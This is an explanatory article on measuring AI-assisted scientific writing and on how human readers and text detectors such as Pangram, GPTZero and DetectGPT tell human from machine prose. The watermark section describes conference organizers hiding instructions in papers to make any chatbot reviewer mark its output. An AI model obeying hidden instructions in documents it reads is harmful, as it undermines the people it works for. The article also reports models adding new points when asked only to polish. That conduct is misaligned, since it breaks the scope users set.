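Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the minimum share of AI-edited abstracts without generating any AI text. They assume that every AI-edited abstract contains the word being counted. If fewer did, the estimated share would be higher. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with an expected 33% without AI editing. The share of AI-edited abstracts was therefore at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about 25%.

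They then used larger sets of words, until nearly every document contained at least one of the words. At that point m must be close to 100%, so the lower bound should be close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, this method's estimate was within two percentage points of it.

### How common AI use has become

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and estimate that 77% of those from 2025 had AI help with the writing, rising to 89% in December. Their estimate for abstracts in 2024 is 31%, more than twice the lower bound that Kobak and colleagues found for a broader set of biomedical abstracts.

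In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) counted articles across research as a whole that contained at least two of eight marker words, such as "crucial" and "pivotal". He assumed that without AI, their number would have kept growing at the fastest rate seen in any year from 2017 to 2022. In 2024, there were about 731,000 more such articles than that rate predicts, equal to 12% of all articles. Use of the colour words "red", "blue" and "yellow", his control, barely changed.

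| Study | Papers | Period | Estimated share with AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues, cited by Gray | Computer science preprints | To September 2024 | Up to 22% |
| Liang and colleagues, cited by Gray | Nature Portfolio journals | To September 2024 | Up to 9% |
| Gray | Articles in all fields | 2024 | About 12% |
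| Siler, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers from four publishers | 2025 | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2025 | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% |

The increase varies by field. Gray compared 2024 with 2016–2022 and found that papers with at least two marker words had become 3.7 times as common in engineering and 2.9 times as common in computer science, but only 1.3 times as common in history, law and philosophy. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5.2 million papers published up to June 2025 and found the fastest growth in the physical sciences, which include engineering and computer science, and slower growth in the social sciences.

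The evidence on mathematics is mixed. In a study of 1.1 million papers, included as a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's team found less AI use in mathematics than in computer science. But Gray found a high rate of marker words in mathematics. Publication delays may also explain some of the differences between fields, because a history article published in 2024 may have been written before its author tried a chatbot.

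In these figures, a paper with one AI-edited paragraph counts the same as a paper written entirely by AI. When Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each full paper, the estimate for December 2025 fell from 89% to 40%. The rate was highest for passages from discussion sections (68%) and lowest for those from methods sections (32%). Many authors therefore seem to use AI on only part of a paper.

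### Why the method fails for a single paper

Researchers can estimate how common AI editing is across a million abstracts without knowing which ones were edited, as long as human word use as a whole is predictable. Some people have always liked the word "crucial", which doesn't affect such an estimate but could lead an editor to wrongly suspect one of them of using AI.

A common marker word such as "these" is weak evidence that an abstract had AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts in December 2025 did. If so, "these" must appear in about 58% of AI-assisted abstracts, compared with 33% of human ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Finding the word in an abstract therefore raises the probability of AI help only from the base rate of 68% to 79%.

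Rare words can be much stronger evidence. Of every 28 biomedical abstracts with "delves" in 2024, only about one would have been expected without AI. But a ban on the word would have caught many authors who hadn't used AI. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that use of "delve" rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, to nearly 15 times its earlier level. If this growth applies to the 37,534 papers from 2024 that the study found with the word, about 2,600 would have contained it anyway. The ban would also have missed most AI-assisted papers, since Gray's estimate of their number that year is about 20 times the number containing "delve".

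Human writing habits also differ between fields. Gray describes a study of abstracts which found that business researchers used marker words more often before ChatGPT's release than researchers in most other fields did after it. An editor who learned what was normal from chemistry papers would wrongly suspect many business researchers of using AI.

Two rare words together are better evidence of AI use than one. In 2022, only 1.3% of papers with "delve" also contained "underscore", but in 2024, 59.3% did. The two words were almost unrelated before ChatGPT, unlike the human errors that haste tends to produce together. AI probably worked on a paper that contains both words, but it may only have polished the text.

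Marker words may also be more common in unsound papers. Gray cites research suggesting that papers with these words are almost twice as likely to be retracted. If one paper in 1,000 were normally retracted (an invented figure), the rate for papers with marker words would be almost two in 1,000, so retraction would still be rare among them.

### What happened after "delve" became notorious

In March and April 2024, several widely discussed studies named words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked these words in the abstracts of 1.3 million arXiv papers. The use of "delve", "intricate" and other well-known markers began to decline almost immediately, while the use of "significant" and "additionally", which had received less attention, continued to rise.

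Geng and Trotta think the decline came too early to be caused by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They think authors kept using AI but removed the words they had heard were signs of it. Authors can also tell the model to avoid these words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it still used them, but less often.

"Is" and "are" have become less common in arXiv abstracts, which Geng and Trotta also attribute to AI. This kind of change is harder to disguise than overuse because, as Gray observes, an author can search for "delve" and replace it, but putting missing words back naturally is difficult. Low counts of these words help researchers who study whole archives, but they are of little use to an editor, because every paper contains "is" and a slightly low count doesn't prove AI use.

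People may also be picking up the models' vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues cite emerging evidence that language models have influenced how people speak. Someone who often reads AI-edited papers could start writing "crucial" more often without using a chatbot, and word counts can't distinguish that person from someone who uses AI. Kobak's and Holzwarth's teams both expect this effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct editing.

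A small change in how often people use marker words without AI could greatly alter the newest estimates. In one version of Holzwarth and colleagues' calculation, 95% of full papers from 2025 contained at least one of 251 marker words. They estimated that AI helped with 68% of the papers, which implies that about 84% would have contained such a word without AI. If people's own habits had raised that figure to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. Surveys give the higher estimate some support. In one from mid-2025 that the team cites, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

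### "Rather than" and other habits

The signs also change as new models appear. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The phrase appeared in 36% of papers from 2019 and 94% from 2026. Longer papers account for part of this increase, but the rate per 1,000 words also rose about sevenfold.

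The researchers then gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked them to write the complete papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol each used "rather than" in all 200 of their papers, while 60 of the human originals contained it. The older GPT-4o used it in only 20, partly because it wrote much shorter papers. The phrase therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for papers by the newer models and about 0.33 for papers by GPT-4o, but an editor seldom knows which model an author used, if any.

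Training may have encouraged chatbots' habit of writing "rather than". Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. In two public collections of such choices, answers containing the phrase had higher odds of being chosen, by 24% in one and 37% in the other, after adjusting for length. Authors can edit the phrase out. Zamaraeva and colleagues, for example, used Claude to draft parts of their paper and removed ten instances by hand.

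Readers often complain about other features of AI style, but the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Stock phrases.** According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), "it is important to note that" was several times as common in text after a language model had modified it. But the phrases that rose most in real papers included "consistent with their intended use", which sounds more like an answer on an ethics form. A change in conference rules could make such a phrase common without any help from AI.
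- **Uniform sentences.** Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tudino and Qin, who found less variety of sentence structure in social science texts generated by ChatGPT. This is indirect evidence about sentence length, and it concerns text that the model wrote from scratch. A human draft with AI corrections may keep most of its original rhythm.
- **Lists of three.** People have long used these for emphasis, and an experiment may simply have three results. Without counts from papers written before and after ChatGPT, there is no way to calculate a likelihood ratio.
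- **Empty summaries.** SciSlopBench found more repeated wording in AI papers, but its measure would miss a conclusion that restates the introduction in new words.
- **Sudden changes of voice.** Holzwarth and colleagues' results make these plausible, since AI use seems to vary even within a methods section. But a change of co-author can have the same effect, as can a methods paragraph copied from the laboratory's last paper.

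### Can people recognise AI writing?

Geng and Trotta cite a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can accurately identify AI-generated text. Gray likewise writes that most automatic tools struggle to match experienced humans.

Zamaraeva and colleagues got a less encouraging result with scientific papers. Two doctoral students who used language models in their own writing read three-sentence passages and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. The table shows how often they chose "LLM" or "probably LLM".

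| Passages | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 2019, with "rather than" | 41% | 24% |
| Human, 2019, without it | 21% | 11% |
| GPT, with "rather than" | 37% | 43% |
| GPT, without it | 22% | 22% |

Neither student distinguished the GPT passages from the human ones reliably better than chance. Both were more suspicious of passages with "rather than", including those people wrote years before ChatGPT. They rarely agreed about which passages came from a model.

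Two of the paper's more experienced authors did a similar test. One attributed one of 14 passages from 2019 to AI, and the other attributed none. Experience in reviewing may therefore reduce false accusations, but 14 passages are too few to show this, and both researchers knew what the study was about. The passages were also only three sentences long, and someone judging a whole paper might do better.

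The same two researchers marked uses of "rather than" that annoyed them, without knowing which year each came from. One was annoyed by 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses, and the other by 8.3% of the 2026 uses and none from 2019. But of the 66 uses that annoyed one researcher, only 19 annoyed the other. Two reviewers may therefore both dislike the style of recent papers and still disagree about particular sentences.

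### "Obviously ChatGPT"

In November 2023, the ecologist E. M. Wolkovich received reviews of a paper she and her co-authors had written about grafted plants. One reviewer called it "obviously ChatGPT". The editor was not sure but also found the writing style unusual. Wolkovich said in an essay for Nature, republished by Dementia Researcher, that she had not used ChatGPT to write any of the paper.

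In a blog post, *I've been mistaken for a chatbot*, a researcher recalls that nobody told her what was unusual about her paper's style, though the journal later suggested changes to make it sound less like ChatGPT. One of the phrases it questioned was "the tyranny of terroir", terroir being the soil and climate that give a wine its character. The phrase is strange evidence of AI writing, because language models tend towards common wording. Some readers of the post found her prose idiosyncratic, and one suggested that five years earlier a reviewer would have noticed this and moved on to the content.

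The reviewer may not have meant to accuse Wolkovich of anything serious, since the same review said there was nothing wrong with using help. But the journal allowed ChatGPT only if authors declared it, and she had not declared any use. She took the comment as an accusation of fraud and objected that the editor had passed it on without evidence.

She had evidence of her own, because she writes in plain text files and tracks them with Git, a program that records successive versions of a file. Her history included notes such as "finally writing!" and "Another 25 mins of writing progress!" She collected these records but decided not to send them, because she did not think she should have to prove she was not a chatbot. She now records her changes every day, although she admits the system isn't foolproof. A determined cheat could paste in AI text a little at a time. Still, months of false starts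 and revisions are far better evidence of who wrote a paper than a reader's impression of the final version.

### Authors writing in a second language

Researchers who write in a second language have good reason to use AI. It can correct their grammar or translate a draft. Without it, they might have to pay an editor or ask a colleague for a favor. In a survey from early 2024 that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, 40% of 1,043 researchers said they used AI to help with translation.

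The country-level estimates fit this explanation. For biomedical papers from 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI use was 85% in South Korea and 82% in China, compared with 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) finds the fastest growth among researchers who may also have the least money and help. But the gap between countries could be smaller than it looks. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and removing its unnatural words.

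Before ChatGPT, many of these words were a sign of fluent English. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 marker words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. A reader who finds "invaluable" natural in a paper from London but suspicious in one from Seoul is partly reacting to where the author is based.

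The base rate of AI use is higher in South Korea, but by Bayes' rule this justifies only the conclusion that the author probably used AI, which most journals allow. He and Bu examined the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025 and found that only 27 banned authors from using AI. Another 3,556 required disclosure, and nearly all of these permitted help with writing and editing. Gray notes that many publishers do not require authors to disclose copy-editing at all. The author's country does not show whether the AI did more than that, or whether anyone checked its work.

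Authors who avoid AI can also attract suspicion. He and Bu warn that even their statistical method may mistake the usual patterns of second-language writing for AI writing, and text detectors have a similar problem. A reviewer may therefore suspect a Korean author's English because it is formulaic when unaided or too polished when edited with AI.

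## Programs that score text as human or machine

The two doctoral students who tried to recognise AI passages by eye did no better than chance. Text detectors, programs that score a passage from its wording alone, do much better, at least when a person or a language model wrote the whole passage. They are less accurate on text that a person drafted and a model revised, which is now common in research.

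### Scores based on predictable wording

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A program feeds a finished passage to a language model and records how probable the model found each word, given the words before it. *Perplexity* combines these probabilities into one number. For a passage of n words with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so a simple detector flags text as machine-written if its perplexity is below a threshold. The LogLikelihood detector uses the average logarithm of the word probabilities, which contains the same information.

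People also write predictable sentences, however, and a chatbot can write surprising ones if someone gives it a strange subject. DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model replaces a few short stretches of the passage with other plausible wording, and the program repeats this many times. It then calculates:

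score = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

A chatbot's wording is usually already highly probable under the model, so most changes make the passage less probable and the score is well above zero. Changes to a person's wording reduce its probability less, so the score is lower. Mitchell's team called this property *probability curvature* because machine text tends to sit near a peak of probability. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, saves time by comparing each word with alternatives that a model generates for the same position.

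Binoculars, from 2024, deals with strange subjects by using two language models:

score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

*Cross-perplexity* measures how unlikely one model's predicted words are, at each point in the passage, according to the other model. If someone asks a chatbot for an essay about a bishop who keeps bees on an oil rig, the subject makes many of the words hard to predict. This raises both the essay's perplexity and its cross-perplexity, so the ratio of the first to the second stays low and the program can still identify the essay as machine text.

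### Classifiers trained on examples

Developers train a classifier on examples instead of choosing a formula like these. They collect human texts, have language models write counterparts on the same subjects, and adjust a neural network until it can tell the two groups apart. Without this pairing, the network might learn only that, for example, recipes in its training data are usually written by humans and essays by AI.

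In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) describe two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, as trained classifiers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across the text. Both descriptions could be right, since a classifier can use perplexity as one of its inputs. Pangram's developers search for human texts that their classifier wrongly flags and use them in further training.

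Such classifiers may be detecting the habits of chatbots rather than machine writing in general. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, describes an experiment in which detectors labelled a model's text as human before the model was trained to be a chatbot, but not afterwards.

General-purpose chatbots have recently become good detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

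Accuracy depends heavily on the chatbot. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged only 55% of texts correctly, and the recent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labeled 14% of fully human texts as AI-written. A chatbot's explanation can also be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date in the text from before language models existed as proof that a human wrote it. When it gave this reason for AI-written text based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

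A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its own text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model slightly favors one half. Anyone with the key can then check for the watermark by counting how often the text uses favored words. Watermarking normally needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Saha and colleagues report that the organizers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, watermarked peer reviews in another way. They hid instructions in the papers sent to reviewers, telling any chatbot that read the file to mark its review. An editor can't use this method on a manuscript that has already been written.

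### Tests on peer reviews, abstracts and papers

Saha and colleagues compared five detectors on peer reviews, which are short but similar in style to papers. They took 3,499 reviews from conferences held between 2013 and 2017 and had language models write new reviews of the same papers or polish the originals. The table shows how many reviews each detector labelled as AI in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts. For Pangram and GPTZero, it counts only reviews labelled "AI", not those labelled "Mixed".

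| Detector | AI-written, basic prompt | AI-written from a reviewer's main points | Human-written, AI-polished | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fast-DetectGPT had caught every basic review in the easier part, where the reviews came from GPT-4o and a Llama model. A detector's accuracy on one generation of models may therefore not carry over to the next. Binoculars caught about as few reviews here as it did whole papers in SciSlopBench. The human reviews are public, so Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on some of them, which would make their false positive rates look lower than they are.

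Epoch AI tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 165 scientific passages from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged one. When models wrote from a short, ordinary prompt, Pangram and Originality.ai caught all 99 scientific passages and GPTZero missed one. But when Epoch AI gave the models five samples of a scientist's writing and asked them to match the style, each detector missed between 24% and 29% of the passages. Misses were much rarer in fiction, at 1% to 5%.

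Results on long papers vary more between detectors. Kharisma describes a study of 160 academic papers at Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Pangram, Turnitin and Copyleaks found no AI text in the human-written papers. But Turnitin, which many universities use, failed to detect any of the fully AI-written papers. Pangram's scores were the most accurate.

The most useful test across disciplines is by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), who ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Neither program flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015. Some of the abstracts from 2023–2025 may have been written with AI help, so a flag on one of them isn't necessarily a mistake.

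| Field | Abstracts, 2023–2025 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 83 | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 79 | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 79 | 26.6% | 15.2% |

AI use is a better explanation for most of the theology flags than uneven detector behavior, which Karr and colleagues infer from the gap between fields. They found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary scored higher, which could put theologians at a disadvantage. But theologians also wrote formal prose in 2013–2015, and the detectors flagged none of their 74 abstracts from that period.

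The reason chemistry has so few flagged abstracts is less clear. When Karr's team had a model rewrite recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 74% of those in chemistry and 92% of those in theology, so it is only somewhat less sensitive to AI text in chemistry. Chemists may have used AI less for their abstracts, or only for corrections too light to detect.

### Developers' figures and independent tests

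Pangram's best-known figure, a false positive rate of 0.0041%, comes from the company itself. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives it alongside a false negative rate of 0.34%, the share of AI text that the program misses. According to Kharisma, the false positive rate was measured on a million samples of English web text rather than on academic papers. The program wrongly flagged about 41 of those samples.

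*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly higher rates for an earlier version of the program on academic writing. The company's undated page *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives 0.001% for scientific abstracts. These rates are all low, but they come from different collections of text and probably different versions of the program, so no single rate should be cited as "Pangram's accuracy".

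Independent researchers have mostly used much smaller samples. Jabarian and Imas (2025) used 1,992 human passages in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, one of the larger tests. According to The Decoder, the passages came from reviews, blog posts, news, novels and résumés, so the test included no research papers. Kharisma reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of the passages, Originality.ai 0.2% and GPTZero 0.7%. Open-source detectors did far worse, with error rates of up to 78% on human text, according to BFI's summary of the research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

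| Test of Pangram | Who ran it | Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickenhaus and colleagues | Developer | 1,000,000 English web texts | 0.0041% |
| Masrour and colleagues | Developer | 62,971 academic texts in English | 0.02% |
| Masrour and colleagues | Developer | 65,053 biomedical papers | 0.01% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Independent | 20,100 web pages from before 2022 | 2 pages (0.01%) |
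| Desai and colleagues | University team with one Pangram co-author | 9,687 English texts of several kinds | None |
| Jabarian and Imas | Independent | 1,992 passages, none academic | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | Independent | 495 passages, a third of them scientific | None |
| Karr and colleagues | Independent | 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 | None |

If a program flags none of n human texts as AI-written, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). This upper limit is 1% for Karr's abstracts and 0.03% for Desai's texts. Confirming a rate as low as 0.0041% would take about 73,000 human texts with no false positives.

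The two false positives among 20,100 web pages are compatible with Pangram's figure of 0.004%, which predicts 0.8 on average, but also with a rate several times higher, such as 0.03%. For an editor, this difference matters less than how the program treats edited text, where error rates can be a hundred times as high.

### Why edited text blurs the two classes

A detector examines wording, but most rules on AI use concern who did the thinking. If an author asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph, it replaces some of the author's words with words that chatbots use often. The paragraph then looks more like machine text, even though the argument is still the author's. If an author instead rewrites a chatbot's ideas in their own words, the result looks human-written.

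Saha and colleagues told models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of reviews without changing their content, which is the mildest kind of help. Pangram and GPTZero each labelled about 3% of the polished reviews "AI", and these were false positives under any policy that allows polishing. Pangram labelled 75% "Human" and about 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "Human" and about 86% "Mixed". The same polished review could therefore get a different label depending on the program used.

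Even a 3% rate can produce many wrong accusations if polishing is common. As an invented example, suppose that AI wrote 10% of a conference's reviews, reviewers used AI to polish another 50%, and the rest had no AI help. Pangram would correctly flag about 9.8% of all reviews and wrongly flag about 1.6%. Roughly one in seven flagged reviews would come from a reviewer who had followed the rules, even though the program wrongly flagged no unaided reviews.

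Detectors flag more extensive editing far more often. Karr and colleagues gave a model abstracts from 2013–2015 and asked it to rewrite them without seeing the rest of the article. They also had it write new abstracts from the full articles. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and 97% of the new ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 84%. In a pool with equal numbers of each, 40% of Pangram's flags would be on rewrites of an author's own text.

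Karr's team prompted for better, more human-sounding prose and required at least some changes. They call this rewriting "light", but it goes well beyond correcting grammar. They also counted any score of 0.5 or more, whereas Saha's team counted only the label "AI". These differences probably explain much of the gap between 64% and 3%.

Authors don't fully control how much a chatbot changes. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points to a review when asked only to polish it. This happened more often if the user attached the paper, set a generous word limit or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. Pangram was also more likely to label the resulting reviews "AI". A reviewer may sincerely believe that the chatbot only corrected the English, even when it added new points.

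Text with mixed authorship is hard to classify even when its origin is known. In one of Saha's conditions, a model expanded a reviewer's main points, averaging 163 words, into a review of 679 words, so it wrote most of the sentences but the judgements were the reviewer's. Pangram labelled 93% of these reviews "AI" and only 6% "Mixed". Pangram's developers had estimated that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated, and Saha and colleagues argue that this figure probably includes many reviews of this kind.

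Researchers do not agree on how much a model must change a text before the text counts as AI-edited. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on benchmarks that count any text revised by a model as AI prose, including a group of texts in which the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. The team did not score Pangram on this group, because a disagreement between Pangram and the benchmark might reflect only their different definitions.

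Translation raises the same problem more strongly, because the translator chooses every word. Saha and colleagues found that translating a review with a language model led to false positives about as often as polishing did, though Grammarly-style corrections did not. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged only one of 600 academic texts (0.17%) translated with Google Translate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as out of scope. A flag on a translated paper is therefore weak evidence of who wrote the original.

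A "Mixed" label is also weaker evidence than an "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both programs rarely labelled an essay "AI", but counting "Mixed" labels too raised their false positive rates, Pangram's considerably.

Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to judge separately whether a text's ideas and its prose came from a human or an AI. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 97% of a sample of 860 texts. However, the examples of AI ideas in human prose were stories. Scientific ideas may give fewer clues to their source, because a person and a chatbot could both propose the same obvious next experiment.

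### What a percentage means

As Schnell warned, a result such as "60% AI" is not the probability that a chatbot wrote the paper. Pangram's score for a passage measures the amount of AI involvement. To train version 3.0, Pangram had models edit human texts and measured how far each edited version was from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then learned to estimate this distance using only the edited version, since a real user won't have the original. In version 3.3, a score up to 0.25 means "human", a score from 0.75 means "AI", and the two bands between mean light and moderate assistance.

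Pangram 4 calculates its score differently, according to Kharisma:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

The program gives a passage a score of 0.5 if it assigns a 100% probability to AI-assisted, but also if it assigns 50% each to human and AI-generated. An editor who sees only the score can't tell whether it reflects strong evidence of AI editing or complete uncertainty about who wrote the passage.

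A percentage for a whole paper combines scores for many parts of it. Pangram 4 divides a long document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores them, and joins the results into labelled passages. The same paragraph can therefore get a different label when someone submits it alone.

This division also affects how an editor should read a few flagged passages. Most of Saha's reviews fitted into one window, so the 3% rate for polished text applies to a window, not a paper. If errors were independent, a polished paper with 20 separate windows would have a 46% chance of at least one false "AI" window, but practically no chance of false results in half of them. One flagged paragraph would therefore be unremarkable, but flags on most of a paper would be strong evidence that AI had done more than polish it.

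The calculation depends heavily on independence, which Saha and colleagues point out nobody has established. An author whose style triggers the detector on page 1 may well trigger it on page 10. Someone who polishes a paper with one chatbot and one prompt also makes the same kind of edit throughout.

A test of Turnitin on 81 essays, reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), suggests that AI detectors may overstate the percentage of AI text when AI use is minor and understate it when use is heavier. A university or journal that allows, say, 20% AI text can't enforce that limit with a measurement this unreliable.

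### Equations, standard wording and short passages

Much of the text in a scientific paper isn't ordinary prose. Masrour and colleagues warn that lists, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations are more likely to cause false positives. They recommend removing headers and footers, and submitting plain text or a Word file where possible, because extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors, especially in equations.

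In Karr's study, abstracts with more digits and symbols tended to get slightly lower AI scores. But a page of equations is different from an abstract with a few numbers, so an editor checking a mathematical paper should run the program on the introduction and discussion, and not assume that the result applies to the proofs.

Perplexity-based detectors are especially likely to mistake stock wording for machine writing. Thousands of medical papers contain a sentence such as "All participants gave written informed consent", so a language model can predict most of its words. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study that found many false positives in literature reviews, probably because of their formulaic style. Methods sections are formulaic too, so they carry the same risk. Trained classifiers can learn that people also write such sentences, which may be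 why Pangram's developers report so few errors on biomedical papers as a whole.

Small changes in layout can also change the result. Kharisma quotes a teacher whose text Pangram flagged, then accepted as human after the teacher removed three bullet symbols without changing the words.

Short passages give a detector less evidence. One unusual word has a large effect on the average over 40 words but almost none over 4,000. Pangram 3.1 required at least 75 words (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*), and version 4 requires 50. The programs accept passages this short but are less accurate on them than on a full page. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* also reports poor results on short segments in texts that a person and a model took turns writing, which is how many authors work with a chatbot.

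### Bias against second-language writers

A 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues made the detectors' bias against non-native English speakers widely known. Of the 91 essays by non-native speakers that they tested, 89 were flagged as AI-written by at least one of seven detectors. According to Schnell, when Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the writing looked more human to the detectors, and the average false positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%.

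The usual explanation is that second-language writers use a smaller vocabulary, which lowers perplexity. But Pellegrina and Helmy describe a 2024 study of essays for the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, in which non-native writers' essays had the highest perplexity and machine text had much lower perplexity. A perplexity-based detector was 99.9% accurate on that collection. Unusual grammar and word choices can make a text harder to predict, while a limited vocabulary can make it easier, so perplexity may depend on the writers and the task.

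A newer study, *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing. Among manuscripts written before ChatGPT, LogLikelihood wrongly flagged 99.8% of the unedited versions, while Binoculars flagged almost none. Editing lowered the false positive rate of some detectors, such as the classifier MAGE (from 16.7% to 7.6%), and raised that of others, such as Fast-DetectGPT (from 25.2% to 31.6%).

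The worst of these results reflect the programs' thresholds more than second-language writing. *Style as a Confound* used each program's standard settings. Saha's team instead adjusted LogLikelihood's threshold on a sample of human reviews, and the program then wrongly flagged none of the other human reviews. An editor who uses a free detector at its standard settings could suspect nearly every author.

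The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 classified all 91 of Liang's essays as human. That is encouraging, but Pangram's developers ran the test, and the essays have been public since 2023. The Brussels study adds a little independent support, because second-language writers wrote its 40 human papers and Pangram found no AI text in any of them.

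Current commercial detectors therefore seem to have largely lost the bias that Liang's team found against unaided writing by second-language authors. These authors may still face more accusations because they are more likely to have a chatbot translate or polish their work.

### Whether better models will defeat detection

Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that every detector must become less useful as machine text approaches human text. Their argument uses the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two. TV is the largest difference, over every possible set of texts, between the chance that a machine text belongs to the set and the chance that a human text does. It ranges from 0, when the two kinds of text have identical distributions, to 1, when they never overlap.

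The texts that a detector flags are one such set. It follows that:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts, however clever its design. Sadasivan's team expressed the limit in terms of AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates gives:

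AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the AUROC can't exceed 0.68. With a TV of 0, it is at most 0.5, the same as guessing.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied later that year that longer samples can restore a detector's power. Suppose that 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones contain some feature, such as a certain rhythm. For this feature in a single sentence, TV is only 0.2. But in 100 independent sentences, the feature would appear about 60 times in machine text and about 40 times in human text. A program that flagged texts with at least 52 such sentences would catch about 96% of machine texts and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones.

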